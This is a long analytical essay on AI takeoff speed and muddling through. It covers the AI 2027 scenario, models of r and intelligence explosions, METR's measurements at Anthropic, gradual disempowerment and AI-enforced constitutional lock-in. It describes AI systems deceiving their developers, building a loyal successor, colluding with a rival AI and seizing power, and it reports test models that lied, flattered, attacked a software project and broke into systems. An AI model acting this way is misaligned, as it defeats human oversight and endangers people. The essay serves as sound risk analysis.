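Karnofsky's path to safety takes time. Developers have to find the faults in one model before a much stronger one arrives, and aligned systems need time to become numerous enough to help. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario without enough time for this, because AI takes over the work of improving AI. It is the clearest account of why muddling through might not last. Both of its endings settle the long-run future by about 2030.

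### OpenBrain and its two endings

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research and uses each one to build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a *progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means a week of work on better methods with AI's help produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes gains from additional chips.

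| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | An improved Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 |

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and someone leaks the news. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. China is close behind, partly because its spies have stolen Agent-2.

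In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor makes itself indispensable to the government. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, fills the world with robot factories, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain isolates Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. The United States pools its companies' chips to keep its lead, then makes a deal with China that a jointly designed AI enforces. Humanity flourishes, but a very small group of people holds enormous power.

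Neither of these two stories includes a muddle, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't argue that one is impossible. According to *AI 2027*, they finished the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They call the scenario one of many possible futures. They also think AI could plausibly move through the events of 2027 up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. At a fifth of the speed, that year's events would take five years, long enough for elections, new laws and many generations of repaired models.

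The dates have moved too. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. But in November 2026, Mowshowitz concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), based on evidence from inside Anthropic, that the real world was several months ahead of the original scenario.

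### From Good to Bostrom

The idea dates back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

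Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue without human help, but no reason to expect it to be fast, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explained how the speed of this takeoff affects whether one project gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. If the takeoff lasts days, a company that is a few months ahead will finish before its nearest rival has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be able to dictate to the others.

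### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

In a simple model of how fast software improves, AI does all the research on software and the number of chips stays fixed. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except its chips, and a doubling of software means that the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The speed depends on *r*, the number of software doublings gained each time the total research effort to date, by people and AIs, doubles.

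Two things happen at every doubling. The next improvement becomes harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But the AI researchers also run on the improved software, so the same chips can now do twice as much research. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the last one. If *r* is above 1, the bigger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

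| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter | 38 months |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 21% shorter | 26 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, so even an unlimited number would fit into about 29 months. Real doubling has a limit, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a case in which software efficiency doubles perhaps five to ten times before it plateaus.

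Muddling through would get hard well before the 29 months are up. The tenth doubling would take about three weeks. Anthropic needed about seven months to find the cyber-security incident of January 2026, and in the seven months before the tenth doubling, software would become about 40 times better. People could still make small corrections, but mostly to systems that their owners had already replaced.

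### What r might be

The best-known case for an *r* above 1 comes from Forethought, a research group in Oxford. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare how fast AI methods have improved with how fast research effort has grown, and conclude that the feedback loop could well overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a central value of 1.2. They estimate about a 60% chance that fully automated research would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

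A range from 0.4 to 3.6 covers outcomes from a rapid stall to an explosion even faster than the one in the table. If *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of being above 1. The estimates don't settle whether an explosion would happen, but they make it hard to dismiss. Both papers also rely heavily on the same earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

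The more basic problem is that twice as many AI researchers may not do twice as much research, because they would share the same chips and many would be waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose they do only 41% more. At *r* = 1.5, the next doubling still needs 1.59 times the effort, so it takes 12% longer than the last one and there is no explosion. An explosion would then require *r* to be above 2.

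Training could also cause delays, because a new AI model takes months to train from scratch. In the *r* = 1.5 schedule, the fifth doubling already takes less than two and a half months. Eth and Davidson reply that better methods have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so these obstacles would shrink as software improved. Their argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but it is much weaker if they can test ideas only at the largest scale, which is limited by the fixed number of chips.

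### Whether a lead of three months is enough

Suppose two companies have equally many chips and follow the same path, but one is three months behind. At *r* = 1.5, the quality of each company's software rises with the cube of 1 ÷ (the time it has left before the doublings run away). When the leader has 24 months left, its rival has 27, so the leader's software is (27 ÷ 24)³, or 1.4 times, as good. The gap then widens:

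| Months the leader has left | How many times better the leader's software is |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 64 |

The follower is never more than three months behind, but the gap grows because progress speeds up and more of it happens in each three months. At *r* = 0.7, the gap from a three-month lag instead shrinks from 1.6 times to 1.2 times after two years and 1.1 times after five, so competitors would stay close enough to restrain each other.

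A large lead is far from enough for lasting control. The leader also has to keep its methods secret. In *AI 2027*, spies copy a whole model, and *Catastrophe through Chaos* assumes that researchers move between companies so often that rivals adopt each new method within a few months. Software eight times as good is also worth no more than eight times as many chips, so a government with a much larger supply of chips could cancel out the lead.

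The leader would also have to act quickly. If software stops improving after ten doublings, the leader is about 8.5 times ahead of its rival when it reaches that limit, but the rival catches up three months later. During those months the leader would need to turn better software into something its rivals could not counter, such as control of their computers or a defence against their missiles. A rival that expected this might attack the leader's data centres first. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own.

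Finally, the AI has to obey its owners. Otherwise the AI holds the decisive strategic advantage, as in the race ending. A victor that met all these conditions would still have to make its control permanent, perhaps with AI that enforces its rules.

All these conditions could hold, and a very fast explosion makes several of them easier to meet. But a high value of *r* doesn't guarantee any of them, and the outcome could stay open if even one fails.

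### What METR found at Anthropic

Researchers can measure how much AI is already helping with AI research, though they can't measure *r* under full automation until someone achieves it. The most detailed attempt is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for which its team spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, chips and staffing.

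METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. The researchers it interviewed saw "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

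The figure depends a good deal on the method. It comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that merges many benchmarks, and other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its rivals tune their models to benchmarks more than it does. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from investigating much further.

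For overall progress to double, research must more than double in speed. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips or data, so the research itself must have sped up by far more. A rough calculation allows a comparison between Anthropic and OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to computing. If computing grows as before, overall progress doubles only when methods improve three times as fast, because half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its own contribution is a progress multiplier of about 2.6.

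OpenBrain reaches that level between late 2026 and January 2027, so METR's central estimate puts Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario in October. The low and high ends of METR's range give multipliers of 1.5 and 4.2, which OpenBrain reaches in early 2026 and around March 2027. So Anthropic could be anywhere from half a year behind the scenario to half a year ahead of it. Revenue has also grown faster than in the scenario. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

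Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each line was worth as much as before, AI coding tools alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption is a large one, since AI can easily write more code than a job requires.

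Doubling the speed of AI research doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because a company might double its speed once by giving every researcher a good assistant and then find each further gain harder to get. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Another year of measurements would help a great deal, but if Cotra's extrapolation is right, it might be too late to use them by then.

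Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold for this situation. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. People who hope to correct course in time need such warnings to be unmistakable, but here two well-informed groups could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

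### Long tasks and good judgement

METR's other well-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. It has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

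The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve than it looked. This affects current models much less because they are working on far longer tasks.

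The sharpest criticism is that the forecasts overstate what AI can do outside the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long.

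A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if real-world horizons also doubled every four months, they would follow the same path as the benchmarks, 20 months behind. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. This is more damaging, because it means the gap is widening. But four months is a short time to establish a trend, and employees may start giving AI messier jobs as it improves.

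The new METR tasks point to a likely reason for the gap. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer automatically, which is possible in coding and mathematics but not when deciding whether a new research direction is worth two years of work.

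These results fit METR's assessment of Anthropic better than they first appear to. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to investigate. By the formula used earlier for slow organisations, an AI that did 90% of the work instantly would make the whole process only ten times faster, because people would still do the other tenth. That is well short of Agent-4's fiftyfold acceleration, but it would still fit a year of research into about five weeks. The model of the explosion depends on full automation, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly about partial automation. That evidence can't show how long the last part will take to automate, and models have recently closed other gaps very quickly.

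### The sceptics and the direction of travel

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. He is broadly sceptical of all three, partly because such extraordinary things rarely happen, so predicting the fastest change in history requires extraordinary evidence.

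That is a sensible starting point, but it has a poor recent record in AI. Williams notes that in 2022 a group of skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July 2025. Kokotajlo, by contrast, foresaw models reasoning step by step, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million in a scenario he wrote in 2021. A few good predictions don't prove that *AI 2027* is right, but they suggest that he and his co-authors understand something about the subject that their critics have often missed.

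Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long doubted that an explosion is near, puts more weight on chips. Research effort and computing power have grown together, so it is hard to tell from the historical data how much researchers would achieve if their numbers grew sharply while their chips stayed the same. This is a central problem for the estimates of *r*.

Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive and that even the best of them dispute the speed and extent of AI progress, not its direction. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses doesn't alter this much, because AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for anyone else. Speed may matter more than direction for muddling through as a path. If the full automation of AI research were ten years away, people would have a decade to find and repair faults, and at a constant annual risk of 1% they would have about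 a 90% chance of getting through it. Delay would help much less with muddling through as a lasting condition, because somebody would still automate AI research eventually and people would then have to live with the results indefinitely.

People have at least had more warning in the real 2026 than in the fictional one. In *AI 2027*, early versions of Agent-1 flatter researchers and lie in a few staged demonstrations, but no incident in ordinary use is as alarming as those involving the Bing chatbot in 2023. In reality, models attacked a software project and broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests more than a year before OpenBrain's committee is due to meet. Developers and governments therefore know more than the committee did and have longer to act on it.

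A slower takeoff could still end badly. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, the step from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. At least three developers stay within six months of each other, and none starts with a decisive lead. War, engineered disease, seizures of power and AI takeover all become serious possibilities at about the same time, while pressure from rivals keeps every government and company from stopping. The people in charge make plausible decisions throughout, but one of these dangers still leads to an irreversible catastrophe.

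## A slow, mild transition that still displaces humans

Humans could lose out even if AI arrives slowly and nobody starts a war or seizes power. In *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raymond Arnold imagines a smooth takeoff with fairly kind AIs and good defences. He still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later, though he thinks 80 years is very unrealistic. His guess also covers less deadly outcomes, in which people upload their minds to computers without quite freely choosing to, or have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like.

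Arnold describes a transition that goes better than he expects, because he wants to show that even people who expect it to go this well should be very worried. In his scenario, experiments on AI of nearly human ability are a reasonable guide to slightly stronger AI. People keep some control over superhuman AIs and use them to build defences that catch any AI trying to set off an intelligence explosion. The new economy has something like property rights, with the Earth set aside as a protected zone. But the AIs stay only partly aligned, so nobody can safely rely on the smartest ones, and no single government or coalition is in charge.

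### How competition could wear kindness away

Arnold takes most of the argument from the economist Robin Hanson. It has five steps:

1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
2. At least one lineage of them decides to gather as many resources as it can. Most may hold back, but one is enough.
3. No authority is strong enough to stop that lineage.
4. The solar system eventually runs out of unclaimed resources, and rivals claim or contest the rest of the universe.
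5. The lineages that expand fastest leave the most descendants, which inherit the habit of expanding. Humans own land, energy and materials that these descendants could use, and are far too slow to defend them.

Hanson described an economy of this kind in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about software copies of human brains. Copying is so cheap that competition pushes the copies' wages down to little more than the cost of running them, and the economy doubles every month or so. Humans can't earn a living, but those who own property or shares grow rich. Hanson expects the copies to respect human property for the year or two that the book covers, partly because they depend on the same laws. Arnold accepts Hanson's account of the competition but doesn't understand why Hanson seems to find the result acceptable.

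Hanson also calls the present the "Dream Time". For most of history, population grew until people had barely enough to live on. In the past few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, so people can afford to look after strangers and put up beautiful, inefficient buildings. Arnold fears that competition among digital minds would end this surplus and much of the kindness that depends on it.

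Arnold doesn't think kind intentions would be enough. He describes playing *Factorio*, a video game about building an industrial base on an alien planet, and trying not to harm the native creatures. At first, the only oil he could find was under one of their colonies, and finding more elsewhere took him a lot of time. Other creatures kept attacking one of his iron mines, and he realised how easy it would be to destroy their small settlement nearby. He also gives historical examples, including the American settlers, whose human values did little to stop them from repeatedly taking land from native peoples.

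An AI might do better by rewriting itself so that it never felt the temptation. Every later generation would also have to stay that way, and AIs that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people could go through many generations in a decade.

### One per cent of the resources

Some invented numbers show how selection works. Suppose expansionists hold 1% of all resources and increase their holdings by 20% a year, while everyone else's grow by 10%. The expansionists start with 1/99 as much as everyone else, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.2 ÷ 1.1 each year. They hold half of everything after

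ln 99 ÷ ln(1.2 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 53 years.

Starting from a much smaller share delays this less than one might expect:

| Expansionists' starting share | Years to reach half, growing 20% against 10% | Years to reach half, growing 100% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 106 | 32 |
| One-millionth | 159 | 48 |

At first, nobody is poorer. After 53 years of growing 10% a year, everyone else has about 156 times what they started with, though their share has fallen from 99% to half. But suppose resources run out and growth stops once the total is 100 times what it was, which takes about 44 years. By then the expansionists hold nearly a third and can grow further only by taking from others. If the shares keep shifting at the same rate, everyone else is back to their original holdings about 106 years from the start and is still losing resources.

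### A tax or a treaty

The result depends on nobody restraining the expansionists. An annual tax of one-twelfth of their holdings would cut their growth from 20% to 10%, since 1.2 × 11/12 = 1.1, and their share would never rise above 1%. A treaty limiting everyone to 10% growth would work equally well. Even a 5% tax would stop the expansionists' share from rising above 40% if the proceeds went to everyone else.

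The tax has to reach nearly everybody. If it misses one expansionist in a hundred, the evaders start with 0.01% of all resources and reach half in about 106 years. But enforcement doesn't have to be quick at these growth rates. An untaxed group's share multiplies by only about 2.4 in ten years, so an agency that took a decade to find each evader could probably cope. If expansionists grew by 100% a year and everyone else by 50%, an evader's share could multiply by almost 18 in the same decade, and enforcement that slow might well fail.

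Selection is also slow to remove habits that barely slow growth. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so minds spread across the solar system would give up very little by leaving it alone. Suppose sparing the Earth reduced a lineage's annual growth from 20% to 19.9%. Less generous rivals starting at 1% of the total would need about 5,500 years to reach half. This seems to me the weakest point in Arnold's timetable, though not a fatal one. If the economy ran a hundred times faster, 5,500 years would become 55. Sparing the Earth would also be a much larger sacrifice early on, while most factories and computers were still there.

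Arnold concedes that superintelligent AIs would probably see the problem and could agree to prevent it, but he worries that they might agree too late. They might experience even a single year as hundreds or thousands of years, and by the end of it many might no longer care about anything the agreement was meant to protect.

The authority enforcing the agreement would also have to stay stronger than any lineage it restrained. Arnold recalls Hanson asking supporters of this kind of proposal whether they are against anything ever changing. So much power could easily cause stagnation, or preserve the values of whoever held it. Arnold agrees, and says this is why the problem is hard. A safeguard would have to allow strange and interesting changes while preventing destructive ones.

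### The steam engine in 1712

One commenter under Arnold's post accepts the label "muddle through" without claiming that muddling is likely to end well. The commenter asks what someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have done to make sure the technology turned out for the best. That person might have foreseen steam-powered mills and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan would have failed, and might have made things much worse. The commenter doesn't see central control of the future as any safer, especially if it begins under today's leaders, because an authoritarian world might offer no escape. Like von Neumann's essay, the comment gives no reason to think that small decisions will be enough.

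In reply, Arnold agreed that nobody could have reasoned their way safely through the Industrial Revolution. His example of good intentions going wrong was the cotton gin, which made slavery far more profitable. But he thinks people can still rule out some plans in advance. Someone who saw an early steam train and didn't expect everything to change would have been preparing for the wrong future.

Arnold also conceded that people might muddle through into finding lasting safeguards. An earlier draft had said that there is no safe muddling through, but he decided this was false. He added that he has no plan for getting such safeguards that doesn't look like muddling in some sense. His argument is therefore against muddling through indefinitely, and people would still have to find the safeguards before selection has gone too far.

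Another commenter points out that humans could lose the rest of the universe without going extinct if they can hold some region of space against any attack, or if their region isn't worth attacking. The commenter doubts that such a defence is possible. But the argument still has a gap, because being outcompeted means getting a smaller share, and a small share of the solar system could support a very large number of people.

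Other commenters reject different parts of the scenario. One expects fast-expanding AIs to have moral value of their own, so their success would be less of a loss. Another says many optimists expect AIs to turn out aligned without anyone ever finding a solution that justifies confidence in advance. Arnold replied that he wasn't arguing against that view. This exception is important because there would be little need to muddle through if it were true.

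### Losing influence without a takeover

Arnold's argument needs at least one lineage that sets out to expand. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence even if no AI tries to take it. People control institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need human workers, taxpayers and officials, and AI could remove that need.

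Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make things for people who have wages to spend. If AI does almost every job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Managers face the same pressure to let AI make decisions. As wages disappear, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, or at least left them too poor to spread it. If AI produces most news, entertainment and companionship, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if its human followers were doing badly.

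A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its policies, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could replace all of them. Politicians would still hold office, but they might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area would make losses in others harder to repair. For example, companies run by AI could pay for lobbying and media campaigns, and voters who had come to trust AI more than people might not object. Each decision could be sensible, as it could be for Lindblom's officials, but the decisions together could still leave humans unable to change course.

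David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If people lived only on government payments, he expects many would feel forced to become full-time activists, since they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give them more. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%.

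The closest existing comparison is with oil states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman neglect their citizens because most of their income comes from oil rather than people's work. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will end up poor.

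Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one. That supports the paper's main recommendation, to tax AI use by the token before governments stop depending on their citizens. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people at all.

### All humans or most of them

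Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote one of the most detailed criticisms, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may no longer earn wages, but points out that humans own the world's capital. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. Humans would still have most of the money, so producers of culture would have to please them.

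Davidson thinks this leads to extreme concentration of power among humans, but not to all humans losing power. If AI is aligned, the leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask it where events were heading and agree to change course. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

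Kulveit replied that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on investments or benefits need the state to keep protecting their income. Unlike a worker, a pensioner who loses their savings can't earn more.

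The example of the King supports both sides. Another participant pointed out that English kings didn't lose power gently. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II fled an invasion that many of his subjects supported. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If rulers usually lose control this way, gradual disempowerment might look much more like an ordinary AI takeover.

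Kulveit's point about culture is harder to answer. Consumers can use money to get what they want, but culture shapes what they want. He noted that anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan have influenced Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replied that humans would own the AIs that produce culture. That helps only if the owners care about more than attention and profit, and the current owners of social media give little reason to expect this.

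Davidson then tried to build the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies sell AIs that don't seek power but also don't fully serve their users. People adopt beliefs that justify relying on these AIs, and prefer AIs that flatter those beliefs. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that put more than 99% of their effort into goals of no value to humans. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the outcome unlikely. One reason is that partial alignment might not last, because millions of fairly well-behaved AIs could spend years working on alignment and would probably make progress.

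I think Davidson is right that a small group of humans keeping power is the more likely result, though that is little comfort to everyone else. If the group's power were permanent, it would also be a decisive outcome as defined earlier, so either result would end the period of muddling through.

### Resistance and the chance to reverse course

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he points out that any one person would be almost powerless if the rest of society united against them. This rarely happens because people don't coordinate well enough. He sees no reason to expect AIs in China and America to do better, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is much more likely.

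Cowen's argument works against fears of an AI conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues don't predict one. Companies can replace their workers without colluding, and competition makes replacement more likely. A powerless individual today also benefits from rules that protect millions of other people, whom the economy still needs.

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a better criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline. The people in them slide towards catastrophe without seriously opposing it. In reality, people would organise, argue and change how they use the technology, perhaps well before the most powerful AI arrived. Jedlička expects the fear of AI to cause major upheavals by itself.

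Muddling through depends on that kind of resistance, and the history of the Factory Acts suggests that it can work. But factory workers could strike because their employers needed them. Resistance would probably be strongest while AI still depended on people, and weaker afterwards, when people would have more need to resist. Resistance can also be harmful, and the upheavals Jedlička expects could do a great deal of damage.

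Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason to wait, because people will understand the problem better once it has begun and will have better AI to help them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of company for AI agents, also expresses little concern, arguing that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and could direct help to people who lose their jobs. Both replies assume that these powers will still work when people decide to use them.

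*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that officials who let AI make decisions lose the skills to question it, which gives them a reason to hand over more. In the paper's simulation, institutions lose the ability to recover after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common remedies such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a simplified model of institutions that don't exist yet. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would make waiting to act riskier than it seems.

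Whether a slow, mild transition counts as muddling through depends mainly on whether people can still take power back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans have no realistic means of restoring their influence, so dependence on AI isn't enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers choose where to go and can refuse to board without flying the plane. A society could hand over a great deal of work on those terms. It would need to check periodically that it could still change the AI's goals or replace it, preferably by doing so, because a right that nobody has used for thirty years may no longer work.

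## A constitution enforced by AI, and how much of the future could be settled this century

A society that drifts into dependence on AI may find it hard to take power back, and a government could deliberately make that impossible. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would let a powerful enough institution pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, builds on that argument and estimates that this century will settle about a third of the long-run future, which leaves a good deal of room for muddling through.

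### How the constitution would work

Suppose that one power already dominates the world, perhaps because it won a race like the one in *AI 2027*. It could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government. In MacAskill's account, it could make its constitution last indefinitely in four steps:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI the means of enforcement. Every military and police robot obeys the constitution, refers unclear cases to the AI, and stops anyone from building robots that don't.
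3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As later AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court has to interpret the Constitution. A stored mind can answer questions that a written text doesn't cover because its authors never considered them.

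Computers can already store information almost perfectly by comparing copies. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. A majority of three copies will then be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, a majority of five once in 100,000, and a majority of nine once in 80 million.

A majority vote doesn't help if all the copies make the same mistake. An AI that enforces a constitution also has to keep learning about a changing world, and what it learns might alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up several fresh copies for each hard case, briefing them in different ways and having them debate the answer. Copies that know less could supervise copies that know more, and object to any conclusion that broke one of the original rules. If some argument reliably corrupted the AIs, the institution could keep them away from it. It could even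 halt philosophy, or all technological progress, so values that wouldn't survive scrutiny might last because nobody could scrutinise them.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could store its values and defend itself. They are less sure that it could keep its AIs' goals from drifting, but they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They discuss what is feasible and say little about whether anyone would do it.

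The plan also depends on alignment. A dominant power would find alignment easier than today's companies do, because human-level AI would be enough for the plan and the power could ban competitors while it used slow, expensive methods. But partial alignment would not be enough. A government that entrusted its constitution to a model like Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project during a test, would have little idea what it was making permanent. Partial alignment causes much of the danger in a muddle, and it also delays this way of ending the muddle. But Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment stays unsolved while AI gets stronger, misaligned AI will probably end up in charge.

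### Why the usual ways out would close

Regimes have usually ended because their leaders died, their subjects rebelled, their neighbours invaded or the world changed around them. MacAskill, and Finnveden and colleagues, argue that advanced AI could remove all four causes.

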